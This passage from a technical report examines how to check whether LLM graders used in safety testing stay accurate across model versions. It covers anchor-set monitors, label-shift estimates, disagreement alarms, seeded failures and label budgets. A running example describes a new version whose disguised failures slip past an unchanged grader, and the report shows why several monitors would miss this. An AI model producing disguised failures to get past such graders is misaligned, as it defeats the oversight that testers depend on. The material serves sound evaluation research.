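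Another group of studies uses item response theory, which estimates the quality of each output and the properties of the grader together. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) treated four wordings of a grading prompt like four questions on an exam. The wordings differed only in typing errors, line breaks and a few synonyms. Each wording had its own thresholds and loading, and all four shared one estimate of each output's quality.

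None of the seven graders was acceptably consistent on every criterion. Results varied most across wordings when the graders judged images, with one measure of variation ranging from 0.16 to 1.32, above the limit of 0.10. On one image-quality criterion, the graders' estimates of quality fell or levelled off as human scores rose. Choi and colleagues suggest that the graders may have been judging something different from what people judged, which would be a failure at the configural level.

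This method can't show that a grader measures two versions alike, because it estimates quality from the grader's own scores. If the grader overrated everything from a new version, the method would count those outputs as better. Choi and colleagues leave tests of differential item functioning to future work. They also say that a reliability below 0.7 suggests that a model lacks the basic capability to be a grader. Zhu objects that this reliability depends on how varied the graded samples are. Another reason for caution is that, in Choi and colleagues' own results, moving from a three-point to a five-point scale raised reliability for the same graders.

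*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) uses a model closer in form to the logistic model above, with a term for how differently each grader responds to a change in how the answers are presented. If the system's version replaced presentation in the model, that term would represent differential item functioning. But when only the presentation changes, the answers stay the same, so each answer can again be matched with itself. The study also estimates quality from what its graders have in common, so its estimate would include any bias they all share.

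Automated graders may struggle with different outputs than people do. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) found that human and language-model graders could agree on the quality of summaries but differ on which ones were hard to judge. If the same is true of safety tests, checking only the outputs that human labellers find difficult could miss many of the grader's errors.

None of these studies tests all the levels of invariance across versions of the system being graded, and apparently no other published study does. Li's study comes closest because it matches different agents' outputs by task and reference label, but it tests for differences rather than equivalence.

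## Can a shift in grader error be detected without fresh human labels?

When a new version arrives, testers have many of its outputs and the grader's verdicts on them, but no reference labels. They would like to tell from the outputs and verdicts alone whether the grader's old error rates still hold.

### Why verdicts alone are not enough

In the hidden regression described earlier, the grader flagged 4.24% of the new version's outputs. Very different situations produce that number:

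| True failure rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flagged rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.64% | 0.90 | 0.99 | 4.24% |
| 6.00% | 0.55 | 0.99 | 4.24% |
| 0% | any value | 0.9576 | 4.24% |

The old version failed 4% of the time, so the first row is an improvement and the second a serious regression. The flagged rate gives testers one equation with three unknowns: the failure rate p, the grader's sensitivity Se, and its specificity. Even if they know specificity is 0.99, every combination of p and Se with p × (Se − 0.01) = 0.0324 fits equally well. Grading more outputs would measure the 4.24% flagged rate more precisely but would not show which row is correct.

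Ameur and colleagues prove more generally that if an agent produces a kind of output that nobody has labelled, one grader's verdicts cannot determine the agent's success rate, even if the grader treats all agents alike. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) makes a similar point about graders that give scores. Correcting the scores requires assuming that the labelled examples resemble the outputs to be corrected, and that neither the grader nor the human raters have changed since the examples were labelled.

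Any method for detecting a shift in grader error without new human labels has to rely on an assumption instead, and it will miss shifts that violate that assumption.

### Anchor sets

Re-scoring an anchor set of frozen, labelled outputs can show whether the grader itself has changed. Yitao Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, turned this idea into a monitor with a guaranteed limit on false alarms. (The author of the coding-agent study is a different Li, Jiapeng Li.)

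In one of the two test settings, a grader scores a stream of chatbot answers on five criteria, each from 0 to 1. After every fifth answer, it also re-scores one of 200 anchors, and the monitor records the gap between its score and the human one. The monitor then bets on whether the gaps have moved. It starts with a stake of 1 and, to look for a harsher grader, updates it after each re-scoring:

new stake = old stake × (1 + λ × (baseline gap − observed gap)).

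The baseline is the average gap when monitoring began, and both gaps are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The size of the bet, λ, may depend only on earlier gaps. A second bet with the opposite sign tests for a more lenient grader.

If the grader hasn't changed, the bets are fair and the expected stake stays at 1. In a fair game, the chance of ever turning 1 into 100 is at most 1%. Five criteria and two directions make ten games, so if testers raise an alarm when any stake reaches 100, their chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 10%, however often they look.

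Repeating an ordinary significance test gives no such protection. Yitao Li compared the betting monitor with a 5% significance test repeated after every re-scoring, which the paper describes as the industry default. The repeated test raised a false alarm in 75% of streams in which nothing had changed, because each repetition added another chance of error, while the betting monitor did so in 3%.

The monitor's power depends heavily on the number of anchors and how often the grader re-scores them. When Yitao Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the grader, no average score moved by more than about 0.07. The monitor detected the change in these shares of runs:

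| Anchors | Re-scoring | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | every 20 outputs | 4 of 60 | 4 of 60 |
| 150 | every 8 outputs | 37 of 60 | 23 of 60 |
| 200 | every 5 outputs | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |

Even with 200 anchors, detecting a shift typically took about 500 outputs, or 100 anchor re-scorings. A team that grades only a few hundred outputs per version would have to re-score its anchors all at once.

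Anchors also help show whether a drop in the scores of live outputs comes from a worse system or a harsher grader. Yitao Li's rule attributes the drop to the grader if the anchor scores trigger an alarm before the live scores do, or within a set number of outputs afterwards. With that window set to 300 outputs and a stricter grading prompt as the actual change, the rule attributed the drop to the grader in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and in all 120 on summaries. With only 50 anchors and a simulated harsher grader, it wrongly attributed the drop to the system in 48 of 60 runs on chatbot answers.

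In half of the 120 runs, however, the system had got worse too. Yitao Li still counts "grader" as the right answer in those runs, because nobody can trust the live scores until someone rechecks the grader. A safety team that took "grader" to mean the system had not got worse would miss a real regression.

### What frozen outputs cannot reveal

Yitao Li proves that only a change in the grader can move the anchor scores. This lets the method attribute a shift in those scores to the grader, but it also prevents the method from detecting the hidden regression, in which the grader is unchanged and the anchors include none of the new version's disguised failures. The monitor is then no more likely to raise an alarm than if there were no regression.

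A change in the grader can also go undetected if testers choose the anchors badly for a safety test. If 4% of the anchors are failures, a fall in sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.55 on those anchors moves the average verdict by only 1.4 points. If half are failures, it moves by 17.5 points. But if testers monitor only the average, even a balanced set won't reveal a grader that begins to miss 10% more of the failures and flag 10% more of the acceptable outputs, because the two changes cancel out. Separate bets on the two kinds of anchor would solve this.

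The average gap can hide many changed verdicts. After the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash, the old and new graders gave the same score to only 63% to 84% of items, depending on the criterion. Verdicts also normally vary somewhat when nobody has deliberately changed the grader, as Jiapeng Li found when submitting the same patches twice. Testers should therefore grade the anchors several times at the start to measure this variation.

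Morandi suggests monitoring a different statistic, the slope of human scores against grader scores. If the slope falls below about 0.3, the grader's scores barely track human judgment, and testers should repair the grader rather than correct its scores. On frozen anchors, the slope misses the same shifts as the gap, and measuring it on new outputs requires new human labels. Morandi tested the underlying correction only with a simulated grader, and used GPT-4's scores in place of human ones.

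### Tests for a change in the outputs

Testers can compare old and new outputs by length, refusal phrases or number of tool calls, or convert each output into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. They then train a simple classifier on these features to tell old outputs from new ones. If it does better than chance on outputs it wasn't trained on, the two versions' outputs differ.

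But a difference in writing doesn't necessarily make the grader less accurate. A new version that uses more bullet points would trigger the alarm even if the grader's errors hadn't changed. Almost any real update changes something about the text, so with enough outputs nearly every update would trigger it.

The differences that matter for safety may also be among the smallest. Suppose all of the old version's failures in the hidden regression are blatant, all of the new version's are disguised, and the acceptable outputs look alike. Only about 6% of the outputs then differ in kind, which makes the shift much harder to detect than a change in formatting. Even the best possible classifier would correctly identify which version wrote an output only 53% of the time.

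Splitting the outputs by topic can help detect small changes. In Yitao Li's experiments on live scores, separate monitors for each topic detected a mild decline confined to one topic at each of three sampling rates, while a monitor that pooled all topics never did. Those monitors compared scores rather than text features, but pooling would also dilute a text change confined to one topic.

A drift test also doesn't show whether the grader has become better or worse. For example, when the mix of tasks shifted towards those that other agents solve, grader error changed in opposite directions for web agents and coding agents. The test is more useful for finding outputs unlike any in the validation sample, so that people can read them.

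### Estimates from the grader's confidence

Many graders can give a probability that an output is a failure. If those probabilities are accurate, testers can estimate the failure rate by averaging them, and the grader's error rate by averaging the probability that each verdict is wrong.

This works only if the grader's probabilities are accurate for the new version. On the old version, 79% of flagged outputs and 0.42% of passed outputs were failures. If the grader assigned exactly those probabilities on both versions, testers would estimate a failure rate of about 3.7% and a sensitivity of 89% for the new version, when the true figures are 6% and 55%. The grader passes disguised failures with the same confidence as harmless answers, so testers can't detect them from its probabilities.

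A method called average thresholded confidence relaxes the assumption. Testers choose a confidence threshold so that the number of old outputs below it equals the number the grader got wrong, here 136 of 10,000. They then count the new outputs below the same threshold and use that as their estimate of the number of errors. The estimate rises towards the true 364 if the grader has low confidence in its grades for disguised failures, but otherwise stays near 136.

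Language-model graders may often show no uncertainty when they are wrong, since Advani's graders usually rated false successes as less suspicious than honest failures. Jiapeng Li asked graders of code for probabilities as well as yes-or-no verdicts, and found that a single grader's probabilities were not consistently more useful than its verdicts for comparing agents. Neither study tested average thresholded confidence.

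### Estimates that assume a change in frequency only

Label-shift methods assume that failures and acceptable outputs each look the same as before, and that only their proportions have changed. Black-box shift estimation, which Lipton, Wang and Smola proposed in 2018, works in three steps:

1. On labelled old outputs, calculate the share with each combination of verdict and true label.
2. On unlabelled new outputs, calculate the share with each verdict.
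3. Find how much more or less common each true label must have become to turn the old verdict shares into the new ones.

In the example, 3.6% of old outputs were flagged failures and 0.96% were flagged acceptable outputs. If failures become w times as common and acceptable outputs v times as common, then

0.036w + 0.0096v = 0.0424 and 0.04w + 0.96v = 1.

The second equation makes the new shares add up to 1. The solution is w = 0.91, so the estimated failure rate is 0.91 × 4%, or 3.64%. With two verdicts and two labels, this method is equivalent to the Rogan–Gladen correction. It also fails if Youden's J is zero, because the equations then have no unique solution. The method assumes that grader error hasn't shifted, so it can't detect a shift.

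A grader with more than two verdicts gives testers a way to check the assumption. Suppose it can answer "flag", "unsure" or "pass", with these rates on the old version:

| | Flag | Unsure | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| True failures | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Acceptable outputs | 1% | 4% | 95% |

If the new version has a flagged rate of 4.24% and only the frequency of failures has changed, the failure rate must be 3.64% and about 4.0% of verdicts must be "unsure". Suppose the true failure rate is 6%, and the grader flags 55% of failures, marks about 35% "unsure" and passes 10%. Then 5.9% of all verdicts will be "unsure". With 10,000 outputs, that is too far from the expected 4.0% to be chance, so the testers know that something other than the frequency of failures has changed.

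The cause of the excess "unsure" verdicts is still unknown, because they could also come from acceptable answers that have become more hedged. The check also depends on the grader hesitating over the new failures. If the grader instead passes 40% of them outright and is unsure about 5%, the "unsure" share is about 4.1% and the check finds nothing.

### Disagreement among graders

When two graders give different yes-or-no verdicts on an output, one of them must be wrong. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, builds an alarm from this fact. Testers set a minimum accuracy for each grader. A program then checks, for every possible split of the true labels between yes and no, whether all the graders could meet their minimums. If no split allows this, at least one grader is below its minimum.

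This reasoning can expose the hidden regression. Suppose testers require a sensitivity of at least 0.90 and a specificity of at least 0.99 from two graders. The original grader flags 424 of the new version's 10,000 outputs, and a second grader, which recognises disguised failures, flags 664. If the first grader meets the requirements, it flags at least 90% of the true failures, so there are at most 471. If the second meets them, it flags at most every true failure plus 1% of the other outputs, so there are at least 570. These limits contradict each other, so at least one grader doesn't meet the requirements.

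The alarm has no false positives relative to the stated requirement, but it doesn't show which grader is at fault. The second grader might be wrongly flagging more outputs. If the second grader also missed disguised failures and flagged 430 outputs, any number of true failures from 334 to 471 would fit, so there would be no alarm.

There is little evidence from real graders. Corrada-Emmanuel's demonstration used only 25 comparisons of chatbot answers, judged by GPT-4 and by the creators of the benchmark. The alarm showed that at least one of the two was no better than 50% accurate on some type of verdict. *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (2024) applied the idea to three language models that graded a fourth model's arithmetic, and one pair disagreed enough to trigger the alarm. Neither test measured how often the alarm detects a real shift.

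Shared mistakes are the main weakness of detection without fresh labels. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) acknowledges that logic alone can never reveal that graders who agree are wrong. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often graders agree on a wrong answer. Nine language models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the majority label as correct.

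All nine models were wrong on 51 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. They agreed unanimously on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of those. Kohli summarises the overlap as an effective number of independent votes,

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of graders and φ the average correlation between their errors. With nine graders and a correlation of 0.39, this gives about 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of similar graders would provide only about 2.6. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings, and the overlap could be smaller on clear-cut failures.

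Choosing graders from different model families helps somewhat because their errors are less correlated. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, the correlation between errors was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. The 21 grader configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still outperformed each individual grader.

Changes in how often graders disagree are an unreliable signal for the same reason. Jiapeng Li's four graders split two against two on 31% of Claude's customer-service conversations and 23% of GPT-4o's, which would have warned a tester that they treated the agents differently. On code, however, the graders all missed more of the stronger agents' failures, and errors in the same direction don't necessarily increase disagreement.

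Latent-class models estimate the failure rate and each grader's error rates from the pattern of agreement among at least three graders. They assume that the graders' errors are independent among items with the same true label. In simulations by Ameur and colleagues, the average error of these estimates rose from about 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points as the graders' errors became more dependent.

### Altered outputs and seeded failures

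Testers can create outputs whose correct verdict they already know. They might insert the same dangerous instruction into harmless answers from both versions and compare how often the grader flags it. This shows whether the new version's style makes the failure harder for the grader to detect. Testers can also create as many failures as they want, even for a safeguard that rarely fails. With 300 inserted failures, an estimated sensitivity of 90% has a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points.

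Chen and colleagues tested graders in this way with edited scientific claims. Some edits changed only the presentation, while others made a claim stronger or broader than its evidence. Seven graders changed their verdicts at these average rates:

| Edit | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|
| Different formatting | 2.9% |
| Different tone | 5.3% |
| Reordered clauses | 8.4% |
| Hedge removed | 21.0% |
| Intensifier added | 23.5% |
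| Population widened | 29.9% |
| Condition removed | 37.9% |
| Quantifier strengthened | 44.5% |

A test using only harmless edits, such as the first three, would have made the graders look reliable. These rates don't directly measure how well the graders detect dangerous content, because a claim that overstates its evidence is much subtler than a working exploit.

The study also shows that a "known" alteration can easily change more than intended. Its generator was supposed to lengthen sentences without changing their meaning, but it added phrases such as "as is well known", which make a claim of their own. For 67% of the items in a first batch of 46, at least two of the three annotators thought the strength of the claim had changed. After an automatic filter removed such phrases, the figure was 11%. So altered outputs still need some human checking, although testers can reuse the checked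 ones with later versions of the grader.

Seeded failures can also be too easy to recognise. Chen and colleagues found that simple rules based only on surface features could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. In one of them, the shorter answer was the right choice 59.7% of the time. If every seeded failure is slightly longer than a normal answer, a grader could appear to detect danger when it is only reacting to length. Testers can check for this by scoring the same set with a rule that uses only length.

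The largest uncertainty is whether the seeded failures resemble those the new version produces. If testers in the running example seed only blatant failures, the grader catches all of them in both versions' outputs, even though its real sensitivity falls to 0.55. A failed test is stronger evidence than a passed one. Mohammadi's inserted faults exposed the grader that read only final replies, but if that grader had passed, it could still have had blind spots that nobody thought to test.

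### Outputs that code can check

A program can verify the answers to some tasks, for example by running a patch against a test suite, trying a generated exploit in an isolated environment, or searching an output for a planted password. Unlike anchors, these checks provide reference labels for the new version's own outputs without new human labeling. Testers can measure the grader's sensitivity and specificity on these tasks for each version and compare the results across versions.

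A difference is direct evidence of a shift on those tasks, provided the checks are right. Jiapeng Li's results suggest the checks are often debatable where the grader's verdict differs from theirs. Besides the 41 test failures mentioned earlier, GPT-5.5 disputed the test result for 86 of 175 patches (49%) that passed the tests but were rejected by most graders. In 18 of the 41, it flagged the tests as possibly stricter than the issue required. If it was right, a change in how often a new version encounters such tests would look like a change in the grader.

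Even if the grader's errors on the subset stay the same, testers can only assume that they stay the same elsewhere. That assumption is doubtful for safety tests, because code can check whether an exploit runs but not whether a vague answer about a toxin gives real help. Hedging and disguise are most likely to mislead a grader on outputs that code can't check. An agent's failures on tasks with a database check may also differ from its failures on open-ended tasks.

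### What an alarm or a silence means

How much a result should change a tester's mind depends on the monitor's detection and false alarm rates. On summaries, the monitor with 200 anchors detected Yitao Li's model switch in 50 of 60 runs and raised false alarms in 2 of 60. If there is a 20% chance that a provider has changed the grader by about as much as in that switch, an alarm would raise the probability to about 86%, and the absence of an alarm would lower it to about 4%. With 50 anchors, the monitor detected the switch in only 4 of 60 runs and raised no false alarms, so the absence of an alarm would lower the probability only to 19%.

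The absence of an alarm from either anchor set would not change the probability of a shift caused by the new version's outputs. A drift test on the text raises an alarm after nearly every update, so its alarm provides little information about the grader. A disagreement alarm proves that some grader has missed its accuracy requirement, but that grader may have been inaccurate on the old version too. Only a comparison on seeded or checkable outputs measures the grader's errors on text from both versions, and only for the failures it includes.

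An alarm about the grader's errors justifies dropping the old error rates and any correction based on them, but the evaluator still doesn't know the new rates. In the running example, a team that learned that the grader had changed would not know whether the failure rate was 3.64% or 6%. If there is no alarm, the evaluator can rule out only shifts that the method would probably have detected. When a new model version may fail in unfamiliar ways, the absence of alarms from any combination of monitors doesn't justify reporting that it fails less often than the old one.

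## How many fresh labels does a new version need?

No monitor can confirm that the grader's old error rates still hold, so testers have to label some of the new version's outputs. The number of labels they need depends on what they want to know. They may want to re-measure the grader's sensitivity to learn how far they can trust its flags. Or they may only need to estimate the difference between the two versions' failure rates, which they can do without working out the grader's error rates.

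### Re-measuring sensitivity

Only true failures carry information about sensitivity. To estimate a sensitivity Se to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, testers need about

n = 1.96² × Se(1 − Se) / d²

failures. For a sensitivity of 0.90 and a margin of 0.10, that is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.01, or about 35. If 4% of outputs are failures, finding 35 means labelling about 875 randomly drawn outputs.

Detecting a fall in sensitivity takes more, because both versions' estimates are uncertain. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, testers need about

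n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [Se_old(1 − Se_old) + Se_new(1 − Se_new)] / (Se_old − Se_new)²

failures from each version.

| Aim | Failures needed | Outputs to label if 4% fail | Outputs to label if 0.5% fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate 0.90 to within 0.10 | 35 | 875 | 7,000 |
| Estimate 0.90 to within 0.05 | 139 | 3,475 | 27,800 |
| Detect a fall from 0.90 to 0.75 | 97 per version | 2,425 per version | 19,400 per version |
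| Detect a fall from 0.90 to 0.55 | 22 per version | 550 per version | 4,400 per version |

These are planning figures, and the smallest ones are rough. A random draw of 875 outputs contains 35 failures on average, but any one draw may contain fewer. For a 90% chance of getting at least 35, testers need to label about 1,070 outputs.

A small validation sample from the old version increases the number of labels needed from the new one. If a team checked its grader on only 40 of the old version's failures, it would need about 300 from the new version to have the same chance of detecting a fall to 0.75. With 31 or fewer old failures, no number of new ones would be enough.

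Estimating specificity takes little extra work when failures are rare. The 875 outputs would include about 840 acceptable ones, enough to estimate a specificity of 0.99 to within 0.7 percentage points.

Checking a grader takes far fewer labels on sets where failures are common. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of sycophancy in language models, people judged that 131 of 299 responses agreed with the user inappropriately. The grader flagged all 131, so its sensitivity on responses like these is probably at least 97%, though it also flagged 24 of the 168 acceptable ones. At a failure rate of 4%, collecting 131 failures would take about 3,300 labelled outputs.

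A grader can agree with people on most items and still miss most of the failures, so a high agreement rate can't replace counting failures. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested language models as checkers of a benchmark of sentence pairs, 5.5% of which were problem cases. The models agreed with the human majority on 94% to 95% of pairs but found only 9% to 20% of the problem cases. A single person agreed with the majority on only 87% of pairs but found 47% of the problem cases.

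### Why labelling the flags is not enough

If a team checks only the outputs that the grader flagged, it can measure the grader's precision but not its sensitivity, because it hasn't looked for failures among the outputs that the grader passed. A team short of labels may be tempted to do this because most of the failures it finds will be among the flagged outputs.

In the hidden regression described earlier, 360 of the 456 flags on the old version were real failures, as were 330 of the 424 on the new one. Precision therefore fell only from 79% to 78%, while sensitivity fell from 90% to 55%. A team that labelled only the flagged outputs, even all 880 of them, would conclude that its grader was about as accurate as before.

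### Prediction-powered inference

Testers who want a failure rate can use the grader's verdicts and a random sample of labels together. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this in three steps:

1. The grader labels all of the new version's outputs.
2. People label a random sample of the same outputs, without seeing the verdicts.
3. Testers measure how far the grader's flagged rate is from the true failure rate in the sample, and correct the flagged rate on the other outputs by that amount.

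Suppose the new version in the hidden regression produces 10,000 outputs, of which 6% are failures, and people label 1,000. By chance, the sample contains only 50 failures, so the labels alone would give a failure rate of 5.0%. The grader flags 37 of the 1,000 labeled outputs (3.7%) and 387 of the other 9,000 (4.3%). In the sample, the flagged rate is 1.3 points below the labeled failure rate, so the corrected estimate is 4.3 + 1.3, or 5.6%. This is closer to the true 6% because the sample's lower flagged rate indicates that it contains unusually few failures.

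The same estimate can be written as

failure rate in the sample + λ × (flagged rate on the other outputs − flagged rate in the sample),

with λ equal to 1. Since the sample is random, the two flagged rates are equal on average and the term in brackets averages zero. The estimate is therefore unbiased however many failures the grader misses, and whether or not it treated the old version differently.

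The tuned form, often called PPI++, lets testers choose λ, the weight on the grader. At zero they ignore it. The best value is

λ = Cov(label, verdict) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(verdict)],

where n is the number of labelled outputs and N the number of others. A grader whose verdicts barely track the labels gets a weight near zero, so it does little harm. Here the best weight is about 0.68, which gives an estimate of 5.4%. That happens to be worse than 5.6% in this sample, but over many samples it is more precise:

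| Method, with the same 1,000 fresh labels | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Labels alone | ±1.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | ±1.25 points |
| Tuned form, λ = 0.68 | ±1.17 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±1.9 points |

The Rogan–Gladen correction does worse than ignoring the grader, because it divides by a J of only 0.54. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, for yes-or-no verdicts, no method is more precise in large samples than the tuned form with the best weight, unless testers make further assumptions.

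None of this works with labels from the old version, because the labeled sample has to come from the outputs whose failure rate the testers want to measure. Fiedler notes that testers need labels on each model's outputs even to check whether the models can share error rates, so reusing a correction saves less labeling than promised. In Fiedler's simulations, the tuned form's 95% intervals contained the true difference about 95% of the time, even when the grader's J differed widely between the two models.

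Ameur and colleagues tested a closely related method in the same simulations where corrections for 48 kinds of output had needed so many old labels. When they labeled a random 12% of the new agent's outputs, the average error was 1.8 to 2.0 points, compared with 7.7 when they carried over 4,800 old labels. They don't say how many outputs the new agent produced, so we can't treat this as a comparison of equal numbers of labels.

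### The paired audit

To compare two versions, testers can draw tasks at random and label both versions' outputs on each. A task scores +1 if only the new version failed, −1 if only the old one did, and 0 if both passed or both failed. The average score is an unbiased estimate of the true difference in failure rate. Testers can make this estimate more precise with the tuned formula, replacing the grader's single verdict on each task with the difference between its verdicts on the two versions.

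Li simulated such audits on the 20 pairs of coding agents and on the web and customer-service agents. Since every task already had a reference label for both agents, Li could draw a sample, calculate an interval and check whether it contained the difference over all the tasks. Widths below are for the whole 95% interval, in percentage points:

| Agents | Tasks labelled | Labels alone | Untuned | Tuned |
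|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 80 | 14.9 | 19.8 | 14.2 |
| Web | 80 | 15.8 | 17.6 | 13.8 |
| Customer service, retail | 40 | 17.3 | not reported | 16.7 |

The grader narrowed the interval by only 5% for coding agents and 13% for web agents. At full weight, it made the interval wider than it would have been without the grader.

The tuned intervals were reliable, however. For coding agents at 80 tasks, they contained the true difference in 94.1% of audits. Intervals based on the grader's verdicts alone contained it in 80.0% of comparisons for coding agents, 76.7% for web agents and 50% for retail customer service. Labelling more tasks also kept improving the tuned estimate. On web agents, its typical error fell to 1.8 points at 160 tasks, while dividing the graded difference by a freshly measured J left an error of about 6 points regardless of audit size.

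Very small audits are less reliable, because testers have to estimate the best weight from the same few labels. Li's tuned intervals for coding agents contained the true value in only 89.5% of audits of 20 tasks. Li suggests 40 tasks as a rough minimum. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents a software package that reports no statistics when there are fewer than 15 human labels.

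For safety tests, even 40 labels are far too few, because 40 outputs from a system that fails 4% of the time would contain one or two failures.

Nor does an honest interval settle a close comparison. A width of 14.2 points means about 7 points either way, and half of Li's version pairs differed by less than 5. The number of tasks needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference D is about

n = 7.85 × (s − D²)(1 − ρ²) / D²,

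where s is the share of tasks on which the two outcomes differ and ρ is the correlation, across tasks, between the graded and true differences. If outcomes differ on 25% of tasks and D is 5 points, Li calculates that testers need 778 tasks without a grader and 613 with one as informative as the typical web-agent grader (ρ = 0.46).

Testers need fewer fresh labels if they only want to know which version did better on a fixed set of tasks, because labelling most of the set removes most of the uncertainty. For a set of 300 tasks, the figures are 217 and 202 labels. The result may not hold for other tasks.

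The same formula gives the number of labels needed to detect the hidden regression, in which failures rise from 4% to 6%. If 1% of tasks fail under both versions, the outcomes differ on 8%, and testers without a grader need about 1,560 tasks, or 3,100 labels. Detecting that the grader's sensitivity has fallen from 0.90 to 0.55 would take only about 900 labels, since 22 failures from each version are enough. Testers therefore need far fewer labels to learn that the grader can't be trusted than to learn which version is safer. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) also derives sample sizes for studies in which a grader rates everything and people rate a subsample.

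### How many labels a grader can save

With unlimited free verdicts from a grader, each fresh label can be worth up to 1 / (1 − ρ²) labels used without the grader, where ρ is now the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the true labels. In the running example, ρ² is 0.70 on the old version and 0.41 on the new one, so a thousand labels would be worth about 3,300 on the old version and 1,700 on the new. When testers have fresh random labels, a decline in the grader's accuracy makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it.

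Dorner and colleagues prove that if the grader is no more accurate at the task than the model it evaluates, ρ² can't exceed one half, so no unbiased method can save more than half of the labels, however many outputs the grader grades. This condition is likely to hold for the newest models, which may be better than any available grader. In their experiments on two benchmarks, savings of more than half were rare and occurred only when the best current models graded much weaker ones.

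A similar limit is easy to reach when failures are rare. If 4% of outputs are failures, a grader that is wrong on 4% of outputs already has a ρ² below one half.

A grader usually saves even less when testers want a difference. Two versions tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so most of what the grader gets right cancels when testers subtract one verdict from the other. Its mistakes cancel less, because it often errs on one version's output and not on the other's. Li shows that if the grader has the same error rates on both versions, and their outcomes and errors are equally variable,

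gain for a difference = gain for a single rate × (1 − r) / (1 − r_e).

The gain is how much each label is worth beyond one label. The correlation between the two versions' outcomes across tasks is r, and the correlation between the grader's errors on the two versions is r_e. If r is 0.6 and r_e is 0.2, the gain halves.

| Agents | Worth of one label for a single rate | Worth of one label for a difference |
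|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1.13 | 1.08 |
| Web | 1.64 | 1.30 |
| Customer service, airline | 1.30 | 1.04 |
| Customer service, retail | 1.16 | 1.07 |

For coding agents, 80 labelled tasks with a grader were about as useful as 87 without one. Averaging the verdicts of three graders raised this ratio from 1.08 to only 1.15. Two safeguards that fail on different prompts would have a lower r, so the grader might lose less of its usefulness there, but nobody seems to have measured this.

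Based on simulations, Arawjo suggests that a grader is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. By that standard, Li's coding graders were too poor to use, with a ρ² of about 0.10 for a single rate, and the web graders were nearly good enough, at about 0.38.

### Checking an audit before it is finished

Audits are expensive, so testers tend to check the results as labels come in and stop once the interval seems decisive. This invalidates an ordinary 95% interval, because every extra look adds a chance of error, as with the repeated significance tests on anchor sets. Stopping when a result looks striking also raises the chance that the reported result is wrong.

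Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits in which testers recalculated the interval after each of 3,000 outputs. Ordinary intervals contained the true rate every time in only 53.5% of the audits. A confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals designed to all contain the true rate, did so in 99.5%.

Their confidence sequence uses the same kind of betting as Yitao Li's monitor for anchor sets, with a separate bet against each possible success rate. Testers exclude a rate from the interval while the stake against it is at least 20 times its starting value. The stake against the true rate has at most a 5% chance of ever getting that high. The final interval is wider than an ordinary one, so a team that can commit to a fixed number of labels and check the results only once is better off with an ordinary interval.

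The guarantee holds only if the true rate stays the same during the audit. If a developer updates the system halfway through and failures rise from 4% to 6%, the bets against 4% stop being fair, and the interval might settle on a blend of the two rates that describes neither version. A change in the grader doesn't break the guarantee, because incoming labels correct its errors. After a system update, testers have to start a new sequence with new labels, so the hypothetical developer who updates the assistant and its filters every 24 hours would have one day to collect them.

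## When should a grader be revalidated, and how often?

Testers can revalidate a grader on fixed dates, such as every three months, or whenever something relevant changes. Fixed dates are easy to plan, but a developer that updates its safeguards every 24 hours would release about 90 versions between two quarterly checks. Checking after each change avoids that gap, but only for changes testers know about. The choice also depends on the kind of check. Re-scoring stored outputs that already have labels takes little enough effort to do with every test, while labelling new outputs takes expert time.

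### What official guidance requires

The closest international guidance is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Nine countries and the European Union published it for outside evaluators. It recommends validating language-model graders against human judgements on a representative sample, and using automated tests alongside "periodic human review". It doesn't define "periodic" or list events that should trigger a new validation. It mainly covers tests of what models can do, and excludes safeguard testing.

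The network also advises evaluators to use the same grader for every model and version they compare, so that any difference comes from the outputs. This prevents errors from changing graders, but Li's coding graders were the same for every agent and still missed far more of some agents' failures than others'. The network doesn't say so explicitly, but a representative sample would have to include outputs from each version in the comparison.

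The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published drafts and a list of open problems. In January 2026, NIST announced a draft of voluntary practices in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and the network was still citing that first draft in July. Another NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), was open for comment until October 6.

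*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on three workshops and 87 papers, lists two open questions: how often to monitor, and how to balance automated monitoring with human checks. The report covers deployed systems rather than graders, but if experts haven't agreed how often to check a system, they probably haven't agreed how often to check its grader.

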